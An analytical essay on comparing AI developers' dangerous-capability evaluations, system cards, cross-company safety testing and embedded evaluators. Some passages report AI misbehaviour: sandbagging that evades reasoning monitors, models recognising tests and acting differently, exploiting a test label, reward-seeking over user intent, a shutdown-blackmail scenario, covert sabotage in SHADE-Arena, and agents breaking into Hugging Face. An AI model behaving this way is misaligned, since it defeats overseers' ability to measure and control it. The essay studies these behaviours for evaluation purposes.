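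## Dangerous-capability tests in developers' system cards

MLCommons runs AILuminate on every chatbot itself, but developers each test whether their own models could help someone build a weapon. They largely use tests that outsiders can't see, and they publish the results in system cards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report such tests for biology and have used some of the same ones, so biology should be one of the easier fields in which to compare their models.

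### Two tests that all three developers used

The Virology Capabilities Test asks what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, or what to do next. It comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Major laboratories share it through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to an Anthropic system card that TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how three reports from spring 2025 presented this test and others:

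| | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | Early set | Apparently the final set | Early set |
| Virology answers | Pick one | Pick all the correct ones | Pick one |
| Experts' virology score | Given | Given | Not given |
| Confidence interval for virology | No | No | Yes |
| ProtocolQA, on lab procedures | Rewritten as open questions | Standard form | Standard form |
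| Other tests | Long-form biorisk questions, tacit knowledge | Long-form virology, bioweapons knowledge, creative biology, computational biology | Public questions on weapons-related biology and chemistry |

The answer format changed the virology scores most. When the models had to pick one answer, o3 and OpenAI's earlier model o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

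TakeoverBench lists 48% for Anthropic's later model Claude Opus 4.5, presumably in the harder format. Claude Opus 4.5 looks much worse than o3 when compared with o3's published 59%, but slightly better when compared with o3's 44%.

Only o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given roughly the same virology test in the same format. Even then, neither report fully describes the elicitation, so one team may have put far more work into its prompts. The most reliable comparisons are between models that the same team tested together, as SecureBio did with o1 and o3.

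The comparison with human experts has the same problem. Google didn't give expert scores, so Reed and colleagues added them to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three, but the experts had taken the virology test in the harder format.

### Thresholds with similar names

Each developer sets its own thresholds for when test results lead to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry. "High" means that a model could help people with basic training make known threats, and "Critical" includes helping experts make new ones. OpenAI placed its new model GPT-6.2 Astra at High in November 2026, and the blogger thezvi quotes the decision in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

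Anthropic uses similar thresholds. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the company already treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. The open question for its newest models is whether they could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Levels" and defines each as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. OpenAI also uses the word "Critical", but for the higher of its two levels, which makes the shared word misleading.

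The thresholds differ more in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Critical level concerns what a model can do without human intervention, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind estimates how far a model could reduce the cost of a serious attack. A model that always needs a person's guidance but halves the attacker's costs would stay below OpenAI's Critical level but might cross Google DeepMind's threshold.

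Anthropic has also changed what its tests are for. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, had a section of "rule-out evaluations", meant to show that a model lacked the next level of ability. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of a later Anthropic card, the policy it adopted in February 2026 gives less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to an overall judgement of risk.

### Three ways to count a refusal

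Models trained for safety refuse some questions in tests of dangerous knowledge. A tester can count a refusal as a wrong answer, count it as a right answer, or leave the question out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, a test of practical laboratory skill, and 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment counts refusals as right answers, Astra refused about 15% of the questions, and leaving those out would give a score of 57.0%.

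SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions and calls the resulting score "refusal-corrected". This is easy to confuse with OpenAI's "refusal-adjusted" score, which is calculated differently. Here the two scores differ by 6.5 points.

OpenAI accidentally provided a good demonstration in October 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that this model has exactly the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and differs in what it will answer. On a private test of biorisk knowledge, OpenAI took each model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts:

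| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score, refusals not counted as right | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Score without the refused questions (calculated) | about 89% | about 86% |

The published scores differ by 15 points although the weights are the same. Excluding refusals leaves only a small gap, in the opposite direction. The last row is approximate because the refusal rates may cover single attempts. Rosalind scored 78.3%, just below OpenAI's 80% threshold for this test, but would score 85.0% if refusals counted as correct.

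A model's name may not reveal which version a developer tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 is offered to a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Their biology scores could differ widely even though the underlying model is the same.

Other test settings can also differ between models by mistake. On the day it released Rosalind, OpenAI corrected Astra's score on another of SecureBio's tests, World Class Bio, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra had been able to search the web, unlike the models it was compared with.

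### OpenAI's biology tests over three releases

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, shows a developer changing its tests between releases. To judge whether Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI kept one test from the card for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, added three and retired two:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus shell | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 | Kept |
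| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | New |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 | New |
| Evolution of a virus and its host (lower is better) | – | 12.58 | 9.40 | New |
| Protein binding | 7.6% | 0.0% | 30% | Retired |
| DNA sequence design | 13.7% | 11.3% | 90% | Retired |

For the new tests, the Astra column gives the better of two scores, one from the normal model and one from a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse.

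OpenAI ran the old model on at least two of the new tests and the new model on the tests the company was about to retire, which makes it possible to link the two sets of tests.

But how Astra compared with Sol depended on the test. Astra did clearly better on one new test, about the same on two others, and worse on both retired ones. If OpenAI had used only its old tests, the card would have shown a slight decline in dangerous biological ability. Nobody could derive a reliable conversion between the old and new tests from these two models, because their ranking changes from test to test.

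The normal model scored 0.40 on the mutation test and the helpful-only version scored 0.35, a difference half as large as the apparent gain from Sol to Astra. Removing refusals shouldn't make a model worse at predicting mutations, so a difference of 0.05 may come from chance or from side effects of the training.

The protein-binding test had a more basic fault. Each task offers five candidate proteins, exactly one of which binds to the target, but OpenAI did not tell the model how many do. Always naming one at random would get 20% of the tasks right on average, so Sol's 7.6% and Astra's 0.0% probably depend more on how many candidates the models named than on their knowledge of biology. OpenAI found that some interim versions of Astra had worked out the number from a label in the test environment containing "single_true". A model that read the label and then guessed would score about 20%,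 two thirds of the threshold.

OpenAI retired the DNA test because another AI model scored it. A high score could mean that Astra had learned to imitate that model's mistakes.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists the same four Critical tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) adds a category called "additional informational assessments". Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes three exploratory biology tests that he had not seen before. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so each result makes up almost 5% of it. By calling such tests "informational", OpenAI at least warns readers not to treat them as evidence for a threshold decision.

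### Why the tests are private and keep changing

Some items would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included 33 questions on biological weapons and the specific steps of making them, and a public answer key would give readers instructions. This reason doesn't apply to every private test. OpenAI's mutation test, for example, uses a well-studied human protein and poses no threat in itself.

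The more general reason for not publishing tests is contamination. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists write out procedures they had personally used and change at least several steps in any that came from a publication. The test has 52 procedures with three questions each. Publishing them would defeat the test's purpose, which is to measure knowledge that nobody can look up.

The same system card reports a score that OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity test that asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. That version is uncontaminated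 only for models whose training data also end before those disclosures. OpenAI's next model will have an advantage on it, as would a rival's model trained on text up to September.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. Twelve experts with doctorates took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI set the threshold at their 80th percentile, 36.4%. Astra scores well above that however its refusals are counted. OpenAI says the test may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it. Anthropic adds tests as its models improve. As far as the reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision know, the most recent automated test for Anthropic's upper threshold, on designing RNA sequences, dates from May 2026.

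### Does a threshold decision need comparable scores?

Developers have a strong answer to complaints about comparability, which is that a system card has to support a decision about whether one model needs stronger safeguards. That decision requires a sound upper estimate of what the model can do, regardless of whether a competitor's model would have scored higher.

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which can only raise the score. This works well when the model is above the threshold, because OpenAI then applies the High safeguards, and an overestimate leads to some unnecessary safeguards. On TroubleshootingBench, Astra is 12 points over the threshold even with the counting method that gives the lowest score, so the decision doesn't depend on the method.

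A test score is weaker evidence that a model is below the capability threshold than that it is above it, because a score is normally only a lower bound on ability. OpenAI tries to get high scores on the Critical tests, for example by using a helpful-only version of the model. Even so, a result like 0.0% on protein binding would be a very poor upper estimate of ability, because random guessing can score 20%.

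The model may also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so, the monitors that read its reasoning could miss it. OpenAI has mostly seen this behaviour under instruction rather than spontaneously. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested, and thezvi worries that this could explain its slightly lower scores on the High-level biology tests.

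The threshold also depends on what the model is compared with. On TroubleshootingBench, it is the 80th percentile score of twelve experts, roughly that of the third-best, so recruiting two or three different people could move it noticeably. To set thresholds for the new Critical tests, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says setting these thresholds was difficult and expects to change them.

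Developers rank models, at least their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues in part that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Relying on such comparisons is a sensible way to save effort, but it requires scores from the same tests under the same conditions.

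I think the defence is a good reason not to require every system card to rank its model against competitors'. It doesn't excuse a developer from keeping its own tests comparable over time, or from describing its elicitation, since the upper estimate depends on it. It also doesn't help a government decide whether two companies with different safeguards are running similar risks. If company A's model exceeds A's threshold and company B's model stays below B's, the government can't tell from the two cards whether B's model is less capable or B set a more lenient threshold.

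### What developers leave out

Reed and colleagues checked the three 2025 reports against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. The criteria cover the test's relevance, construction and grading, the elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the conclusions.

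For each criterion, the researchers noted the best reporting of any test in the three reports. By this generous measure, the developers together fully met 8 of the 23 criteria, partly met 8 and missed 7. Every individual test fell well short of that combined result. OpenAI's best, ProtocolQA, at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's best 11 of 23 and Google's best 5 of 19.

The missing items included example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what result would have disproved the conclusion. Only the example questions are hard to publish for safety reasons, since elicitation details such as the number of attempts and the tools a model had rarely help anyone build a weapon.

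Some of this is a matter of judgement. McCaslin led the work on STREAM and also helped to apply it. Usually two of the three researchers scored each test independently before the group settled disagreements, and they sent their findings to the companies for comment. Reviewers can still differ. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit campaigning on AI risks, appears to credit Google with some human baselines, while Reed and colleagues found none.

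The three reports also predate the checklist, and Reed and colleagues picked them because they were among the most detailed available. Other companies published less or nothing. The Astra card does better on some points. For instance, it explains what was wrong with the two biology tests that OpenAI retired.

*Evaluation Cards* covers public reporting much more broadly, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The researchers checked whether the record for each combination of model, benchmark and metric included basic settings such as the temperature, prompt template and token limit. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers had provided none.

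For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second result to check a score against. In 51.9% of the groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, not only safety tests, and they come from a database that may lack settings a developer reported in a PDF. The groups with several reporters are also a small and probably unusual sample, since people repeat tests that are popular or disputed. A difference of more than 5% does not necessarily mean that somebody made a mistake, because it can come from different setups, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. But if half of the repeated public results disagree by that much, there is little reason to expect private results, which nobody repeats, to be more reproducible.

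### What the EU asks for

The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter requires that evaluations of the most serious risks be reproducible as well as valid, and defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

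A developer can meet this requirement without publishing its test items, either by having an independent party reproduce the results or by giving the European Commission's AI Office secure access to the data, code and elicitation methods. Its report to the AI Office also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but the public gets a summary at most.

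The code therefore requires reproducible scores but not comparable ones, so two signatories can both comply while using different questions, graders and thresholds. Because the AI Office may hold several companies' methods, it could identify the few pairs of scores that measure the same thing, which readers of system cards can't do.

### Disclosing part of a test

A developer could disclose a lot about a test at little risk without publishing the test itself. The most useful disclosure might be the percentages of questions in each test that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and refused to answer. Anyone could then calculate the score under any of the three rules for refusals. A developer could also publish a hash of the file of questions, which would let it prove later that two models had faced the same questions without revealing any of them.

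Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary. An example from the 33 weapons questions would show whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which Anthropic's description leaves unclear. Publishing one question would keep most of the test secret, but the developer would choose it and has every reason to pick one that makes the test look good.

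Random samples avoid that problem, but five items are too few to find most faults. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If a private test were equally flawed, even a reader who could spot every flaw would find none in five random items about 41% of the time. With 20 items, the chance falls to about 3%. An outside expert under a confidentiality agreement could check that many, and STREAM gives credit for withheld details if a third party vouches for them.

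An outsider can judge whether one developer's estimate is sound if the developer discloses enough about its test. But if Anthropic and OpenAI test their models on different sets of secret questions, an outsider can't compare the scores, even with complete descriptions of both tests. A comparison would require someone to give both models the same questions.

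## Private safety tests run on several developers' models

Occasionally, one team has given the same secret safety tests to models from more than one company, a comparison that developers' system cards don't offer. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models from both companies the same task, a simulated attack on a corporate network.

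### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exchange. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in June and early July, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models and reported their results alongside those of the same four OpenAI models. Each company used the other's public API and relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models so that the tests could run. The results therefore describe the models, not ChatGPT or the Claude app.

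Anthropic's largest test used a Claude model as an automated auditor. The auditor started from 250 prompts, invented situations, played the user and pressed the tested model over many turns. Another Claude model graded the conversations, normally without being told which model it was grading. Each misuse score averages about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

| Tester | Behaviour tested | Main result |
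|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with harmful requests | o3 and Sonnet 4 cautious, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often permissive |
| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | Rare: about 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Flattering or agreeing too readily | A problem to some degree for every model except o3 |
| OpenAI | Following the system's instructions over the user's | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
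| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models behind o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Avoiding false statements, without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements |
| OpenAI | Scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals | Lowest rates for o3 and Sonnet 4 |

Both companies warned against reading these results as a ranking. OpenAI wasn't aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it knew its own models far better and had different access to them. Anthropic offered only broad impressions. It called the auditor's absolute scores meaningless because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of starting prompts, but it thought clear differences between models usually reflected real differences in behaviour.

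### How the setups favoured some models

Anthropic had built and tuned its harness for Claude. The harness put tool calls into the text of the conversation, whereas OpenAI's API has a separate mechanism for them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations, most often by claiming to use a tool and then ending the turn without calling it. The harness also dropped the models' private reasoning between turns, as the Standard harness does on ARC-AGI-3. Bowman and colleagues don't think the tool problems substantially changed the results on misuse and flattery, but say these problems complicate tests that rely heavily on tools.

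A model can appear safe in those tests because it is less capable. SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's tests, gives an agent an ordinary main task and a harmful side task, and measures whether the agent completes the side task without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributes most of this gap to differences in capability in a harness that didn't suit OpenAI's models, so it also divides each model's success rate on the side tasks by its rate on the main tasks. If model A completes 60% of the main tasks and 30% of the side tasks, and model B completes 20% and 10%, both have a ratio of 0.5, although A committed sabotage three times as often. The ratio is a rough correction, because losing its earlier reasoning may hurt a model more on one kind of task than on the other.

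The two companies also used different settings for the same Claude models. Anthropic's auditor tested them with extended reasoning off, while OpenAI left reasoning on in most of its tests. OpenAI found that Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning on, and that the Claude models resisted one kind of jailbreak better with it off. Combining the two reports' results for Opus 4 therefore mixes results from two configurations.

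Another problem is that each company had designed some of its tests around its own models' weaknesses. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused prompts that human testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models, so it expected Claude to do well.

Anthropic's blackmail test has a similar history. In its fictional scenario, a model learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how researchers closed off the harmless options one by one. If a model tried to email the chief executive, they added a line saying that he was on a plane. Another company's model might try a harmless option that the researchers hadn't closed off. Anthropic also had to modify the scenario to run it on o3 and o4-mini, so it warns that their blackmail rates of 9% and 1% aren't directly comparable with the other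 models' rates. Tests developed this way probably make other companies' models look safer than they are, at least until somebody spends as long searching for those models' weaknesses.

Anthropic also ran a second automated auditor 50 times on each model, this time using many short conversations. OpenAI's models again seemed somewhat easier to misuse overall, but o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models. The finding about misuse deserves more trust than the one about o3 because both methods produced it.

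OpenAI concluded that more standardised evaluation software would make future exchanges easier, and that government institutes and other independent evaluators could help with this. Anthropic expected close coordination with other developers to remain a small part of its testing because of the work involved. It thought releasing test materials openly would scale better, although the tests would no longer be private.

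### One simulated network, two companies

AISI's test is a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

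In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. The intervals below use the exact binomial method, which suits small samples.

| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
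| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

AISI ran all three itself, on the same network, with the same goal and a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. These conditions allow a much better comparison than two system cards do. However, neither post describes the harness or the reasoning settings for this test, so readers can't check whether those matched too.

The later checkpoint finished twice as often as GPT-5.5, but ten attempts are too few to show that it is better. Fisher's exact test makes this precise. Together the two models made 20 attempts and completed nine. If they were equally good, every way of distributing the nine successes over the 20 attempts would be equally likely. There are 167,960 ways, and in 62,120 of them one model gets at least six of the nine successes. Therefore

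p = 62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The same calculation applies to the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. If one model is at 3 of 10, the other would need at least 9 of 10 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, since 8 of 10 gives p ≈ 0.07.

The equal scores of GPT-5.5 and the first checkpoint are no more conclusive, because each is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts per model, which could take up to 4 billion tokens per model. The result would still apply only to this network.

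Results on AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", are some further evidence that the later checkpoint is stronger. The first checkpoint never finished, while the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of completed steps could also help, because it distinguishes an attempt that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 2. AISI plots this average against the number of tokens used, but the number of attempts varies along some of the lines. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, for instance, each made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens and only five with up to 100 million.

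The token budget can create a difference between models too. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. The six longest would take an expert eight hours or more. Under the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, and that recent models benefit most from a larger budget. It keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are too high to distinguish between the models.

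A high score on the network tests also doesn't show that a model could attack a well-defended company. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Every model faced the same easy conditions, so they affect the ranking less than they affect conclusions about real attacks.

### When a model recognises the test

Taking over AISI's network shows that a model is capable of it, even if the model suspects a test, though a failure could be deliberate. Tests of behaviour give weaker evidence, because testers want to know what the model would do in ordinary use, and a model that recognises the test may act differently.

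This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that model A complies with 10% of harmful requests in ordinary use and model B with 20%, and that both always refuse when they recognise a test. A recognises 20% of the test items and B recognises 70%:

| | Complies in ordinary use | Recognises the test | Complies in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 10% × 0.8 = 8% |
| Model B | 20% | 70% | 20% × 0.3 = 6% |

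B is twice as likely as A to comply with a harmful request from a real user, but gets the better score. This can happen even if the items, the grader and the harness are identical for both models.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the problem is real, and that some models recognise tests more often than others. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. The same collaboration found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what the user asked for. Such a model would do best on tests where it can predict what the grader will reward. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, so test recognition may cause even one developer's scores to drift over time.

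Testers could correct the scores if they knew how often each model recognised a test and how much that changed its behaviour. To find out, they can search the model's private reasoning for remarks about being tested, but developers usually hide this reasoning from outsiders. When Anthropic examined OpenAI's models, it had to leave out the tests that needed this reasoning. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

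Testers could learn more from a controlled experiment that gives each model the same scenario in two versions, one that looks artificial and one with realistic names, files and mistakes. If model A takes harmful actions at the same rate in both versions but model B's rate triples in the realistic one, B's ordinary score is misleading. According to Transformer, AISI complained in July 2025 that many scheming tests had no control conditions and relied on anecdotes.

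Developers' private tests also differ in how artificial they look, which depends on who wrote them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results provide much information beyond the test's specific settings.

### Outside testers with one standard method

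The exchange and AISI's network test were special efforts, but a more ambitious proposal would make outside testing routine. Every score in a launch announcement or system card would come from an independent organisation using one published method. The developer would give the tester API access to a near-final model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted, and the tester would commit to publishing the results at launch. Different organisations could specialise in biology, cybersecurity or coding, and draw money from companies, governments and donors so that none depended on a single funder. Developers could also hand over their private tests, which the tester would run on several companies' models without publishing the test items.

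That last part would address the problem with system cards, since one team would run OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology tests on both companies' models. But the developer shouldn't choose the tests, because it could leave out those on which its model does badly. The testers would need a fixed list of safety tests.

The model for this proposal is Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first criticized the tests as so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Testing is still voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has made its tests harder over the years and states that ratings from different periods aren't comparable.

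The precedent shows that rivals can accept a common test none of them controls, and that a test can change without misleading people. It is less helpful on three other points.

First, car buyers worry about being in a crash themselves, whereas most victims of an AI-assisted attack never bought the product. Safety ratings may therefore do less for sales of AI models than for sales of cars. Governments and large companies could give developers an incentive to have their models tested by buying only models that an outside organisation has tested.

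Like MLCommons' ban on comparing versions, Euro NCAP's label doesn't show whether the products have become safer. As a partial remedy for public benchmarks, the proposal suggests that developers could agree on shared methods and publish joint results for current and retired models until independent testers exist. This would help link old tests to new ones.

Crash testers can buy a car from a dealer, and the next car off the production line will be almost identical, whereas an AI developer can change its service at any time without customers noticing. Test detection has been a problem with cars as well as AI models. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to study what models do in real use.

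### Harnesses and late changes

The proposal deals with tailored harnesses by having the tester report two scores, one from the standard setup and one from the developer's own tools. ARC Prize already does this for ARC-AGI-3. It works well when developers want high scores, but on a test of dangerous abilities, a developer has little reason to supply the tools that make its model look most dangerous. In that case, the second score should come from a tester with the time and money to get the most out of an unfamiliar model. Anthropic's trouble with OpenAI's tool calls shows that even a team of experts can get this wrong.

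Outside testers also have difficulty verifying that the model they tested is the one released. Before GPT-5.5's release, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for many different requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. A week's notice makes this likely, because if a tester finds a serious fault on day five, the developer has two days to repair it and no time is left to test the repair.

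Testers could rerun part of the test on the public service after launch. This would catch a missing filter or a large change in the model but not smaller changes, just as ten attempts at AISI's network couldn't distinguish two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. A secure enclave could prove that the weights are the same as those tested, if developers were willing to serve customers from one.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

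Developers have so far chosen a different kind of outside scrutiny. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. NPR reports that at the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House document that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

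The two companies' pledges went further than the document. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI spoke of editorial independence. But by early October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

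Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

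Anthropic later gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its employees. The researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publish its own assessments. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it finds those requests justified. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

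OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company links them to its commitments under the White House document. Their subjects differ:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice.
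- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model through rewards.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

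The assessors have less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

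Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Apollo's researchers can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

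Access like this can answer questions that no benchmark can, such as whether a developer's private tests are sound or what happened during training. It does little to help compare developers, which was never its main purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Each project at OpenAI examines different claims, and nobody has agreed to examine the same claims in the same way at Anthropic.

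To protect trade secrets, the companies have considered barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, Reuters reports. This would make comparison even harder. If the rule covered whole organisations, no evaluator could run the same private test inside both companies. METR already works with both, but on different assignments. At Anthropic it assesses the company's risks, incidents and safety practices, while the first phase of its work at OpenAI covers a single training run.

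## METR's time horizon: keeping one scale while the tasks change

METR, which now examines both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, is better known for a public measure called the time horizon. It expresses a model's ability as a length of human work, such as four hours, and METR has used it to put models from GPT-2 to the strongest of 2026 on one chart. No single set of tasks could cover that range, since GPT-2 fails nearly all of METR's tasks and the newest models solve nearly all of them. METR has therefore had to change its tasks, software and calculations while keeping the unit. Developers have the same problem when they replace a safety test with a harder one.

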